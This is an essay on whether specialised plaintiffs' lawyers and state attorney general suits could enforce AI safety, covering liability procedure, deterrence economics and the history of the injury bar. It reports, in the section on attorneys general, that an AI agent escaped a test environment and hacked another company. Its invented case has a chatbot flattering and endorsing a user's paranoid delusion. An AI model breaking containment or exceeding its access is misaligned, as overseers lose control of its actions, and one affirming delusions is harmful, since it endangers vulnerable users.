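# Could specialised litigation become a major enforcement force for AI safety?

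## How private lawsuits enforce product safety

American products liability law makes a manufacturer or seller pay when its product injures someone. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) traces the law's modern strength to the 1960s, when courts began to adopt strict liability, under which an injured person does not have to show that the company was careless. From the 1980s, many states passed laws that limited what victims could recover. Supporters of strong liability say that it compensates the injured and gives companies a reason to make safer products, an effect lawyers call deterrence.

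Since 2024 lawyers have brought such claims against AI developers, the companies that train and release AI models, mostly over suicides, delusions and violence that the plaintiffs link to chatbots. Many of these lawyers specialise in suing one industry at a time. Lawyers like them forced some earlier industries to reveal hidden safety evidence and change their products, but mostly won payments from others. Which outcome is more likely for AI depends a good deal on how lawsuits work, especially who pays for them and at what stage they usually end.

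### One claim, from complaint to settlement

In an invented case, a man named Ruiz talks to a chatbot every night for four months about his suspicion that someone is poisoning his food. The chatbot agrees with him and praises his vigilance. Ruiz stops eating, collapses, and leaves hospital with permanent kidney damage, for which he blames the chatbot's developer.

Ruiz can't pay a lawyer by the hour, so he looks for one who will work for a contingency fee: nothing if he loses, and a share of the money, say a third, if he wins. The lawyer does some arithmetic. If the claim is worth $1 million and has an even chance of winning, the expected fee is $1,000,000 × 1/2 × 1/3, or about $167,000. Experts in psychiatry and machine learning, plus months of reading the developer's internal documents, might cost $600,000. On those numbers no sensible lawyer takes the case alone. With forty clients who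 tell similar stories, the expected fees come to about $6.7 million, while much of the $600,000 stays the same, because the same documents and experts serve all forty. This is why mass litigation exists, and also why a person with an unusual injury may find no lawyer at all. (The forty cases aren't independent bets, though. If a judge rejects the shared expert, they may all fail together.)

Ruiz begins the suit by filing a complaint, a document in which he says what happened, why the law entitles him to a remedy, and what he wants. According to the federal judiciary's website, U.S. Courts, a court can award money, declare the parties' rights, or issue an injunction, which is an order to do or stop doing something. Ruiz asks for money on two main grounds.

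A plaintiff can claim negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care, for instance by cutting short its safety testing to meet a release date. A plaintiff can also claim strict product liability, which does not require proof that the developer was careless. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* lists what the plaintiff has to prove under strict liability: a commercial seller sold the product, the product was already defective when sold, the plaintiff was injured, and the defect caused the injury.

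A product can be defective in several ways, including in its design or its warnings. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a guide by lawyers who defend companies, gives the two usual arguments that a chatbot's design is defective: it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. In a failure-to-warn claim, the product might be acceptable if users knew the danger, but nobody told them. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, plaintiffs in the existing suits allege both design defects and failure to warn, and say that developers could have built safer versions and did not.

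In a design claim, a plaintiff normally points to a part and shows how an engineer could have made it differently. This is harder with AI, because no engineer wrote the sentence that encouraged Ruiz. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the developer Anthropic, conceding that nobody knows precisely why a model produces the words it does. But Ruiz's lawyer doesn't need to explain the sentence. It may be enough to show that a filter for delusional conversations, or a limit on four-hour sessions, was feasible and would have helped.

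Causation is probably the harder problem. Actual causation depends on whether Ruiz would have starved himself anyway. Proximate causation depends on whether the link between the design and the injury is close enough to make the developer legally responsible. The developer will point to Ruiz's earlier illness, and psychiatrists may not be able to determine what caused any single patient to starve himself.

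Before any of this reaches a jury, the developer files a motion to dismiss, arguing that the law offers Ruiz no remedy even if everything in the complaint is true. Chatbot makers can argue that a chatbot is a service and not a product, that its output is speech under the First Amendment, and that they come under Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from suits over what other people post. Courts have split on whether social media platforms are products. In an early chatbot case, against the company Character.AI, a federal judge let product claims go ahead because they concerned specific design features.

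A plaintiff who survives this motion hasn't won the case but has gained leverage. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for business lawyers, notes that even a company with the better legal argument may face broad demands for information about its design decisions and internal tests. It may also face pressure to settle, which comes more from the unpredictability of juries than from the odds of losing.

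Those demands come in discovery, the stage when each side can compel the other to hand over documents, data and testimony. Ruiz's lawyer asks for every test of how often the model agrees with deluded users, and for the messages in which staff argued about the release date. She also takes depositions, in which employees answer questions under oath before trial. The developer has to respond even if no regulator has ever asked for this information.

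The public may never see this evidence. The developer will ask the judge for a protective order to keep the documents confidential. U.S. Courts also tells journalists that evidence exchanged in discovery is not part of the trial record and that they have no right to attend depositions. Ruiz's lawyer can therefore learn what the developer knew without other users or the legislature finding out.

After discovery, either side can move for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide the case without a trial because no real dispute of fact remains and the law clearly favours that side. Ruiz could lose at this stage if the judge finds his psychiatrist's method unreliable, because he may then have no evidence of causation to show a jury.

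Other people have now filed suits similar to his. When there are many such suits, the courts can place them before one judge in a coordinated proceeding, called multidistrict litigation (MDL) in the federal courts and a JCCP in California's. Each plaintiff keeps a separate claim, unlike in a class action, where a few people sue on behalf of everyone. In February 2026, a San Francisco court set up a JCCP for twelve cases against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to the National Law Review.

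The judge can't try hundreds of cases, so the lawyers prepare a few bellwether trials, early trials whose results help both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth. Suppose Ruiz's case is one of them. He only has to persuade the jury that his account is more likely true than not, the standard that U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* calls a "preponderance of the evidence." If he succeeds, compensatory damages cover his hospital bills, lost wages and suffering. If the jury also decides that executives knew of the danger and released the model anyway, it may add punitive damages, which go beyond his loss to punish the company and warn others. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages must be "both reasonable and proportionate" to the harm, as quoted in a Justia primer. Even punitive damages of nine times a $1 million loss would be a small sum for a company with billions in revenue.

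Ruiz's case will probably end before trial, as the overwhelming majority of civil cases do. Many settle, and the terms often stay private. In a mass settlement, the developer typically pays a sum for the whole group, and an administrator divides it by severity of injury. The agreement can also include conduct terms, which require the company to change what it does. But Ruiz has medical bills, and his lawyer's fee is a third of the money recovered, so neither gains much by holding out for a better safety filter. Some plaintiffs do care about conduct terms. Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide, also wants to stop the company from training models on children's data, according to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*.

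### Why the United States relies on private suits

Other rich countries also let injured people sue, but they rely less on those suits to police companies. *Litigation and Reform* (Farhang, 2011) reports that Americans filed more than 1.6 million suits to enforce federal laws in about a decade, and that private parties litigated about 97 percent of them. This shows how much Americans rely on private suits for enforcement, though the figure covers fields such as antitrust, civil rights and consumer protection, not injury claims like Ruiz's, which mostly arise under state law.

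*Private Enforcement of Statutory and Administrative Law in the United States* (Burbank, Farhang and Kritzer, 2011) emphasises institutions in explaining why the country relies on private lawsuits. It rejects the popular explanation that Americans love suing, citing evidence that most are reluctant to sue. A Congress that distrusts the president can write a law that private lawyers will enforce even if a hostile agency won't. Congress also gave plaintiffs and lawyers more financial reason to sue. It passed ten statutes letting winning plaintiffs recover legal fees, or multiplied or punitive damages, in the 1960s and sixty in the 1970s. Contingency fees and class actions made suing easier still. The paper's correspondent in Australia reported considerable reluctance there to allow contingency fees, and its English correspondent wrote that Europeans do not regard private actions "as performing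 a public enforcement function."

Robert Kagan, the political scientist who named this system "adversarial legalism", also traces it to mistrust of bureaucracy. He says in The Regulatory Review's *Regulation in a Litigious State* that litigation should play as small a part in regulation as possible because it is costly, very slow and "often infuriating", though he thinks it is essential against companies that persistently break the rules. The slowness matters more than usual for AI, because a developer may replace a model several times before a suit over the original reaches a jury.

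### State attorneys general and the firms they hire

A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can bring a very different case against the same developer over the same chatbot. The state usually relies on consumer protection law, which forbids companies to mislead customers, or on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the public. It can argue that the company's safety claims were false without proving that the chatbot injured Ruiz in particular, which removes much of the causation problem. It also often asks first for changes to the company's practices. In a suit that no private client with a hospital bill would bring, California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, after one of its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into another company (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes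 after the Hugging Face hack*).

The lawyers, however, are often the same. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, in separate complaints with long identical passages and shared counsel. Six months earlier, the attorney general's office in Iowa, one of the eight, had asked permission to hire a private firm on a contingent fee. It explained in *Retention of Special Counsel* (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) that the claims were new, that no court had yet taken such a case to judgment, and that the work would need extensive resources. Florida's outside counsel is Keller Postman, a firm that represents plaintiffs in mass actions. Its web page announcing Florida's suit, *Florida files first in the nation lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam* (Keller Postman, 2026), has a form where people can sign up as clients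 over talcum powder, weedkiller or social media addiction.

A small state may be unable to sue without hiring outside firms on contingency. Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, told Bloomberg Government that his consumer team has six or seven lawyers on a given day (*States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements*, 2025). The law bars federal agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, from hiring firms this way (Frankfurt Kurnit, *Private Law Firms Are Quietly Powering State Privacy Enforcement*).

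The drawback is that the private lawyers' incentives may shape the state's case. A former Maryland attorney general told Bloomberg Government that firms "always shop cases" to the states. Texas's outside firm stood to earn as much as $371 million from the state's $1.38 billion privacy settlement with Google, which did not require Google to change its business practices. Most of the critics in that article defend companies for a living, and one settlement isn't a pattern, but it shows that a government can settle a case without requiring the company to change its conduct.

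### Specialists and defensive practice

A specialised plaintiffs' bar is a group of lawyers who repeatedly sue one industry and share documents, experts and money. One is forming around AI. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which earlier sued social media companies, and the Tech Justice Law Project brought Garcia's suit. The firm running Kentucky's case against Character.AI had a leading role in the opioid and social media litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), an article by lawyers who defend companies in such cases.

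Pressure from specialists will change what developers do, but some of those changes won't make anyone safer. A defensive practice is one that lowers a company's legal exposure without making users safer, or whose drawbacks outweigh its safety benefit. For example, a company might stop writing down its safety concerns so that discovery will find nothing, which protects only the company. Disclaimers are a nearly as clear example, and they can reduce liability. When a radio host sued OpenAI over false statements about him, the company escaped liability in part because it had warned that its output is sometimes wrong, the ABA Journal reports.

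Age limits are hard to classify as either safety measures or defensive practice. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar minors from open-ended chat. The ban presumably protects some teenagers from the kind of attachment that Garcia describes. It also excludes lonely teenagers who found the conversations comforting, and they may lie about their age or move to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. The company's legal exposure falls in both cases. The classification depends on how many users are in each group and where the excluded ones go, which can't be determined from the announcement alone.

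### Four tests

Lawsuits can be numerous and expensive without enforcing much. We would want to see four things before calling them a major enforcement force for AI safety.

1. Companies expect to be sued and to pay. Deterrence works through expectation, so the payment has to be likely enough, soon enough and large enough to affect a decision to release a model. A surprise verdict six years later comes too late for that.
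2. Suits expose facts that regulators lack. It is not enough for plaintiffs' lawyers to read the internal tests under a protective order. The facts have to reach people who can act on them for users who never sued.
3. Suits change designs and not only wording. In Ruiz's case, a model that stops endorsing his delusion would count. A new line in the terms of service that tells him not to rely on it would not.
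4. Suits reach the gravest harms. A lawsuit needs an injured plaintiff, a provable cause and a defendant able to pay. Litigation might make chatbots much more careful with suicidal teenagers and still do nothing about a model that helps someone to attack a power grid.

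## What economic theory predicts

The economics of accident law starts from the idea that a company will take the right amount of care if it has to pay for the harm it causes. Most of the complications arise because companies usually pay for only part of that harm. Specialised lawyers matter because they can increase how much companies pay.

### When care pays

The standard model owes much to the economist Steven Shavell. His *Liability for Accidents* (2005) assumes that a company spends *x* on care, that the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises, and that an accident does harm *h*. The total expected cost to society is *x + p(x)h*. More care is worthwhile as long as another dollar spent on it prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. Under strict liability the company pays for both the care and the harm, so its costs equal society's, and it chooses the level of care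 that minimises them.

Suppose a developer could spend $20 million on a safety system that would cut the expected harm from its chatbot from $50 million to $10 million. (Expected harm is the harm multiplied by its probability, so $50 million could mean a one-in-ten chance of $500 million.) The total cost to society, including the system, would fall from $50 million to $30 million, so the developer ought to buy it. But if the developer pays for only 10% of the harm, its expected bill falls from $5 million to $1 million. It would be spending $20 million to save $4 million, so it doesn't buy the system. If it pays a share *s* of the harm, the system saves it *s* × $40 million, which covers the cost once *s* reaches 50%.

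A company could plausibly pay for 10% of the harm it causes, for example if one victim in four sues and those who sue recover 40% of their losses on average. Its own legal bills add to the deterrent, though. If a company pays for a third of the harm and spends half that amount on its defence, its total costs equal 50% of the harm.

Because of this threshold, counting lawsuits can be a misleading way to measure enforcement. If the developer's share rises from 10% to 45%, its expected payments rise from $5 million to $22.5 million and the plaintiffs' lawyers earn more, but the developer still doesn't buy the safety system. It would buy cheaper precautions. Even at 10%, a precaution pays for itself if each dollar spent on it prevents ten dollars of harm. Real developers choose among dozens of precautions, so their behaviour should change gradually, starting with the cheapest changes.

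Under negligence, a company that meets the court's standard of care owes nothing. If the court treats the safety system as the standard, buying it removes the developer's whole liability, and the share needed to make it worthwhile drops from 50% to 40%. But the developer then pays nothing for the $10 million of harm that remains. Suppose the chatbot is worth $25 million to society and the developer captures all of that value. Running it with the safety system costs society $30 million, including the remaining harm, so society would be better off without it. The developer pays only $20 million, so it releases the chatbot anyway. As Shavell shows, negligence can lead companies to take proper care and still do too much of a dangerous activity.

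### What specialists add

Victims weigh the cost of suing against what they can recover, and they have no reason to count the accidents that their willingness to sue would prevent. Shavell gives an example in which harm of 100 is certain unless the company spends 1 on care, which cuts the chance to 1%. Because suing would cost the victim 200, nobody sues, the company takes no care, and society loses 100. If victims could commit themselves to sue, the company would spend the 1, and the expected total cost, including the occasional lawsuit, would be 4. There can also be too much litigation. About half of American tort suits concern car accidents, yet drivers already have good reasons not to crash, so Shavell suspects that much of this litigation is wasteful.

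A specialist can bring down the cost of a lawsuit. The law professor Marc Galanter explained how in a 1974 essay, "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead". He distinguished "one-shotters", who go to court once, from "repeat players", such as insurers, who fight the same kind of case many times. Repeat players know the procedure and the judges, spread the cost of experts over many cases, and can risk losing one. A precedent is of little use to a one-shotter with hospital bills, but repeat players can benefit from it in later cases, so they can settle the cases that might set a bad precedent and fight the ones that might set a good one.

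Without specialists on the other side, the developer is the only repeat player. If it faces 200 claims worth $3 million each, it has $600 million at stake, and a $30 million defence costs it $150,000 per claim. No single plaintiff can match that spending, but a lawyer who represents many of them might.

Whether a lawyer will sue an AI developer depends on how many cases she expects to bring against it. Suppose that preparing to sue costs $5 million, mostly for experts and for obtaining and reading the developer's internal documents. Each case yields $3 million if she wins, her fee is 40%, and her chance of winning is 50%. A case is then worth $3 million × 0.4 × 0.5 = $0.6 million to her on average. Eight cases would bring in $4.8 million and nine would bring in $5.4 million, so she needs at least nine to cover the preparation.

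Past that point, she has already spent the $5 million, so each new client costs her only the work specific to that client. If that work costs $100,000, she breaks even on a claim worth $500,000, which no lawyer starting from nothing would have taken. More victims can therefore sue, and the developer pays for a larger share of the harm.

Several firms can also reach nine cases together, for example three firms with three cases each. But if a protective order forbids them to share the developer's documents, each firm has to repeat much of the work and may need nearly nine cases of its own. A developer might also settle the first few claims generously before handing over any documents, so that no firm ever makes the investment.

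### How liability misfires

**Unclear standards.** Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in "Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards" (1986) that a vague legal standard can produce too much care or too little. Suppose the same developer, for which $20 million is the right amount to spend, would pay in full if a jury found it negligent.

Suppose a developer that spends $20 million on preventing harm has a 50% chance of losing in court and paying for the remaining $10 million of harm. Its expected total cost is $25 million. If spending $24 million would reduce the harm only to $9 million but cut the chance of losing to 5%, the expected total would be about $24.5 million. The developer would therefore spend an extra $4 million to prevent $1 million of harm.

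If juries are instead erratic, a developer that takes no care loses 40% of the time, and one that spends $20 million on care loses 30% of the time. The expected cost is $20 million without care and $23 million with it, so the developer takes no care. The two cases differ in how much a company can improve its odds in court by being careful.

Shavell notes that negligence gives companies too little reason to take precautions that courts can't observe, because courts can't include those precautions in the standard of care. A jury can easily check whether a chatbot displayed a warning, for example, but will struggle to judge whether the developer chose its training data with care. A developer worried about being sued will therefore tend to spend on warnings and paperwork, which is one way that liability produces defensive practice.

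The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* (2012) points out that a new product can be safer than the one it replaces but still carry unfamiliar risks, and that a legal system biased against unfamiliar risks will discourage it. This could easily apply to chatbots, because a court hearing a case about a user's suicide won't hear from the users whom the chatbot talked out of suicide.

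**Companies that can't pay.** A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it causes. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) models this by replacing the harm *h* in the company's calculation with *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance that someone sues and *y* is the company's assets. Suppose a developer with $200 million in assets runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the developer's expected liability is at most $200,000. A $1 million precaution that halved the risk would reduce expected harm by $5 million but the developer's expected liability by at most $100,000, so the developer would lose money by taking it. In this model, care rises with the size of the possible harm only until the harm equals the company's assets, so the developer would take no more care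 to prevent a $10 billion disaster than a $200 million one.

A small AI company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) considers start-ups that sell automated legal advice. Such a company can serve thousands of people at low cost, so one systematic error could do far more damage than the company could pay for. The paper recommends liability insurance, with premiums that depend on how well the service performs. This would work best if insurers can tell how careful a company is, because insurance otherwise weakens the incentive to take care, as Shavell shows. A company with few assets has little reason to buy insurance, so the law would probably have to require it.

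**Lawyers and clients.** A contingency fee gives the lawyer a stake in winning, but she and her client can still disagree about when to stop. Go back to the $3 million case with a 50% chance of success and a 40% fee. At trial the client can expect $0.9 million. The lawyer can expect $0.6 million, or $0.3 million if the trial costs her $300,000 that she can't recover. The developer offers $1 million to settle. The client would get $0.6 million and the lawyer $0.4 million, so she gains from the settlement while he, on average, loses. (He may want it anyway, because he can't afford to gamble.)

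Galanter saw another handicap for plaintiffs' lawyers, even specialists. An insurer's lawyer may give up one case to get a better rule for the next hundred, but a plaintiffs' lawyer who did this would betray the client whose case she gave up.

Conduct terms have a different problem, which is that the people who would benefit from them don't take part in the negotiations. Suppose the plaintiffs ask for the $20 million safety system as part of a settlement, and the developer offers an extra $5 million in cash if they drop the demand. Everyone negotiating is better off if the plaintiffs accept, so this can happen without any corruption.

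Economists would worry less than most people about a settlement that only pays for past injuries. In their model, a developer that expects to pay for more than half of the harm it causes in future will buy the safety system without being ordered to. Such a settlement can therefore make products safer, provided the developer believes it will have to pay again.

### The "uneasy case" debate

The best-known sceptical argument comes from the same school of economics. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) accept that liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but argue that its benefit is only the safety it adds beyond what customers and regulators already demand. Customers can abandon a product they think is dangerous. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules, and Audi's sales dropped by 69%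 after reports that its cars accelerated on their own. Regulators also watch popular products closely. Studies of light aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine found no measurable gain in safety as lawsuits multiplied.

Polinsky and Shavell weigh this small benefit against a large cost. They compare the system to a cash machine that charges $100 for every $100 withdrawn, because victims receive roughly half of what it spends. Legal costs also raise prices. If a widget costs $10 to make and does $1 of harm on average, people should buy it when it's worth more than $11 to them. Legal costs of 40 cents on each side raise the effective price to $11.80, so people who value the widget at between $11 and $11.80 don't buy it, even though they should. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that liability often does more harm than good for widely sold products.

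Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that critics hold liability to a standard of proof that markets and regulators don't have to meet. Customers may stop buying a dangerous product only after it has hurt many people. Defective Firestone tyres, for example, probably killed several hundred before the recall. Regulators run short of money and depend on companies for information. Goldberg and Zipursky also object that the studies critics cite compare stricter liability with ordinary negligence, so they don't show how safe products would be if nobody could sue. They add that if liability and regulation duplicate each other, that is as much a reason to cut regulation as to cut liability.

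Their most important point for AI is that these forces aren't independent. Journalists and regulators sometimes learn about a danger because somebody sued. When a fall in sales began with a lawsuit, it is a mistake to credit the market for it or to assume that the market would work as well without lawsuits.

In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, a reply to their critics, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) say they never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products. They also say their critics call the case for product liability easy without weighing the costs. They agree that lawsuits can publicise dangers, but doubt that this matters much for popular products, whose problems tend to become known anyway.

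The argument depends on that last claim, which looks weaker for chatbots than for cars. Although chatbots are widely sold, Polinsky and Shavell themselves say that markets respond poorly when a harm is rare, delayed, concealed or hard to trace to the product. A delusion that grows over months of private conversation can be all of these. Users may even prefer a more dangerous chatbot if it agrees with them more. Chatbots also don't go through anything like the clinical trials that American regulators require for new drugs. Polinsky and Shavell also think the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers to the company, because strangers can't punish it by shopping elsewhere. These victims include anyone attacked by a user whom a chatbot encouraged. The sceptics' own reasoning therefore supports liability for some AI harms, although legal costs remain a concern.

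### Lawsuits or regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983; published in a law journal in 1984) argues that four conditions determine whether liability or regulation is the better tool.

- **Knowledge.** Liability is better when companies understand their risks better than a regulator does, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them. AI developers usually know more about their models than any agency.
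- **Ability to pay.** Regulation is better when the harm could exceed the company's assets. A rich developer can pay for the injury of one user, but many start-ups could not pay for a thousand.
- **Chance of a suit.** Regulation is also better when victims are unlikely to sue, perhaps because the harm is spread thinly or is hard to trace. This is the condition that a specialised plaintiffs' bar can do most to change.
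- **Administrative cost.** Regulators have to check companies whether or not anything has gone wrong, while courts act only after an injury. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, counts this in favour of negligence. It is compatible with the cash machine comparison, since lawsuits can be expensive for each victim and still cheaper in total than inspecting everybody.

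These conditions allow regulation and liability to be used together. In Shavell's formal model, the regulator can't tell dangerous companies from safe ones, so it sets one standard for all of them. Suppose one developer's chatbot could do $10 million of harm and another's $90 million. A standard that suits the $50 million average makes the safer developer spend too much on safety and lets the more dangerous one spend too little. If both also face lawsuits, the more dangerous developer has a reason to exceed the standard, and the regulator can lower it for everyone.

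When lawsuits are very unlikely or companies' assets are very small, liability adds nothing to regulation, because no company does more than the regulator requires. The model assumes that companies act on the risks they perceive. If every company underestimates the same danger, the threat of a lawsuit won't correct the mistake, though a better-informed regulator could.

### Predictions that evidence can test

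If the deterrence model is roughly right, companies under legal pressure should make cheap changes early, and expensive ones only when they expect to pay for much of the harm. Adding warnings and helpline numbers without changing how the product works would be consistent with a company expecting to pay for only a small share. If a company redesigned its product at great expense while paying victims very little, concern for its reputation or pressure from its regulator would be a more likely cause than litigation.

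The investment example implies that filings will start slowly and then rise quickly. Few lawyers are likely to sue until somebody has paid for the documents and experts, but after that lawyers are likely to take even modest claims. If filings rose sharply before discovery had produced anything useful, publicity or advertising would be a better explanation.

Economic theory predicts that settlements will consist mostly of money. Terms governing the defendant's conduct should be more common when a negotiating party, such as a state attorney general or a bereaved parent, wants them for their own sake.

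Economic theory predicts that unclear standards will lead developers to shift spending towards precautions that a jury can see. It also predicts that small developers will respond less than rich ones to the same verdict, so it would be a bad sign if risky products moved to companies with few assets to lose. "The Uneasy Case for Product Liability" implies that lawsuits improve safety most where customers and regulators could not see the danger, and add little elsewhere.

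Deterrence is difficult to observe because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes takes care, and the lawsuit never happens. Few lawsuits could mean that liability works very well or that victims can't find a lawyer. To tell which, researchers have to measure injuries as well as lawsuits.

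## How earlier plaintiffs' lawyers built expertise

In the economic model, a specialist spends $5 million on preparation and earns it back over nine or more cases. Hardly any plaintiffs' lawyers in the 1940s had that much money, and most worked alone. A lawyer whose client had lost a hand had no reliable way to find out how much the claim was worth, while the insurer had already paid dozens like it. Plaintiffs' lawyers took decades to catch up. Lawyers who sue AI developers inherit much of what that generation built, but they will have to rebuild some of it.

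### Learning what an injury was worth

Early injury lawyers faced legal obstacles and disdain from their own profession. Many states still regarded the contingency fee as unprofessional, if not illegal, according to NCJI's *David v. Goliath* (2019), the trial lawyers' association's own history. Judges could throw out a worker's claim if a fellow worker had caused the accident. Other lawyers called the few who took such cases ambulance chasers.

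In 1946 a small group of lawyers who represented injured workers founded the National Association of Claimants' Compensation Attorneys, or NACCA. *Bureaucratic Legalism, American Style* (Witt, 2007) explains that it began largely as a lobby, because legislatures set the benefits for injured workers and the lawyers' fees rose and fell with those benefits. Melvin Belli, a San Francisco trial lawyer, wanted NACCA to admit lawyers who sued over other accidents. Samuel Horovitz, its co-founder, told him that NACCA didn't want them. Belli made his case at the 1949 convention, where the members overruled Horovitz, and a year later they elected Belli president.

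Belli's most useful contribution was probably his treatise *Modern Damages*, which collected settlements and verdicts from around the country, with body parts listed down one side of the page and dollar values down the other. Insurers had always had this information. *Modern Damages* let a small-town lawyer with one amputation case tell whether an offer was far too low.

Witt presents Belli and Roscoe Pound, a former dean of Harvard Law School, as partners in a campaign to keep accident claims in the courts. But in *Roscoe Pound, Melvin Belli, and the Personal-Injury Bar* (2009), Page, who was an editor on NACCA's journal in the early 1960s, finds no good evidence that the two men ever worked together systematically. In his account, the driving force was Horovitz, who toured the country recruiting members at his own expense, and the association's main business was training. If Page is right,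 training lawyers matters more to building a specialised bar than having famous ones. According to the Capital Research Center, a critic of trial lawyers, the association, now the American Association for Justice, has more than 100 groups for lawyers with similar cases, including one for trampolines and another for pressure cookers.

Referrals also move cases towards specialists. Witt reports that a lawyer who refers a case typically keeps a third of the fee. If a client recovers $3 million and the fee is 40%, the referring lawyer collects $400,000 from a case he couldn't have run himself. Because his share grows with the recovery, he has a reason to choose a good specialist. His work is finished, so unlike the specialist, he loses nothing if she spends another year holding out for a better offer.

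Specialists seem to get better results. Kritzer (2001), in *From Litigators of Ordinary Cases to Litigators of Extraordinary Cases*, cites a study of injury claims in which 67% of specialists got a "good" result for the client, against 47% of other lawyers. Kritzer's own study of cases filed in court, which wasn't limited to injuries, found no such advantage. Referrals make the comparison difficult, because a specialist who receives the strongest claims should win more often even if she is no more skilled.

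Expertise in pricing injuries doesn't necessarily make anything safer. Witt notes that as more car accident victims hired lawyers, a smaller share of claims led to lawsuits. Both sides knew the going rate, so they settled. This system, which he calls a private bureaucracy, pays people with broken legs fairly quickly. But neither side needs to see a carmaker's crash tests to negotiate a settlement, so a lawyer can do this work for decades without learning how to prove that a fuel tank was badly designed.

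### Paying for the next case

Proving a design defect takes money. Yeazell (2001) argued in *Re-Financing Civil Litigation* that "changes in capitalization affect the outcome of cases" even if the law stays the same. *Re-Re-Financing Civil Litigation*, an essay in his honour, traces where plaintiffs' lawyers have found their capital.

At first, plaintiffs' lawyers funded cases with their own money, paying for this month's experts with last month's settlements. A suit over a defective product often costs more than $100,000, not counting the lawyers' time, so a few losses in a row could ruin a lawyer. A Texas lawyer told researchers that he refers all his medical malpractice cases to others because "easily you can spend $100,000 without blinking."

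Lawyers then began to invest in each other's cases. In the 1980s, the team representing veterans in a lawsuit over Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, ran out of money. Six lawyers agreed to put in $200,000 each, in return for three times as much if the veterans won. The team later amended the deal, and a court struck it down. Banks also started lending to lawyers, usually against their personal assets.

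The firms that won big cases no longer needed much help. Ness Motley, a South Carolina firm, built up its money and staff in asbestos cases and then took a leading role against the tobacco companies. Kritzer describes a similar advantage at Robins Kaplan, a 200-lawyer Minnesota firm that sued the maker of the Copper-7 contraceptive device. Another lawyer with many Copper-7 clients said of the firm, "They were able to make the case. We weren't." Above all, past wins allow a firm to survive a defeat, so it can try an argument that no court has accepted yet and turn down a settlement that a poorer firm would have to take.

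Since the mid-1990s, plaintiffs' lawyers have also been able to borrow from specialised lenders. Some charge 15% to 20% a year and require repayment even if the case fails, which must make an early settlement tempting. Others collect only if the case succeeds, and charge far more. In the essay's example, preparation costs $100,000 and the lender's charge adds $140,000. If the client pays both plus a 33% fee, a $500,000 settlement leaves him $95,000, instead of the $235,000 he would have had without the lender's charge. He will probably want to hold out for more, and if he then loses at trial, the loan does not have to be repaid. Such loans could therefore send more cases to trial, including more weak ones.

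Outside money is now common in the largest cases. *Where's the Insurance in Mass Tort Litigation?* reports that many firms in mass litigation rely on funding they repay only if they win. Investment funds backed the suits over 3M's military earplugs and over contaminated water at the Marine base Camp Lejeune, and the two sets of suits together stand to pay out close to $30 billion, according to Ivashkiv (2025).

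Loans to law firms change how quickly a new group of specialist lawyers can form. When lawyers had to fund cases with money from earlier wins, those who had money had usually shown some skill. A lender can now fund a beginner, and *Re-Re-Financing Civil Litigation* warns that a beginner who loses may set a precedent that hurts other lawyers' clients. Lawyers suing AI developers can raise money before they have won anything, but they still have to learn how a developer trains and tests a model. A loan speeds up that learning only to the extent that it pays for experts.

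### Asbestos

Claude Tomplait, an insulation worker, had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs caused by inhaled asbestos fibres. He sued Johns Manville and several other manufacturers in the 1960s and lost, according to *The History of Asbestos Litigation* by the plaintiffs' firm Simmons Hanly Conroy. His lawyer, Ward Stephenson of Orange, Texas, sued again on behalf of Clarence Borel, who had worked with insulation for 33 years and died before his case reached a jury.

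Stephenson won the second time, and in 1973 a federal appeals court upheld the verdict. The opinion, *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (Wisdom, 1973), holds a manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert and requires it to keep up with the science, test its products and warn the people who use them. Information about the dangers of asbestos had been publicly available for more than thirty years, according to ELR's summary of the ruling, *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973). Later plaintiffs could therefore win without showing what any executive had known. The jury had awarded Borel's family only about $79,000, but thousands of insulation workers had similar histories.

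In 1981 a trial judge tried to bind manufacturers to the findings in *Borel* so that new plaintiffs wouldn't have to prove them again, but the Fifth Circuit reversed the decision in *Hardy v. Johns-Manville Sales Corporation*. Every plaintiff still had to prove that asbestos products were defective, which gave a large advantage to lawyers who had the proof ready.

Part of that proof came from a witness, Barry Castleman, who was a consultant to environmental groups. In Toxic Docs' *Introduction* to his papers, he recalls that plaintiffs' lawyers asked him in 1976 to find out what doctors and companies had known about asbestos and when. An expert who testifies in many cases learns which questions to expect, but the companies' lawyers can also read his old testimony.

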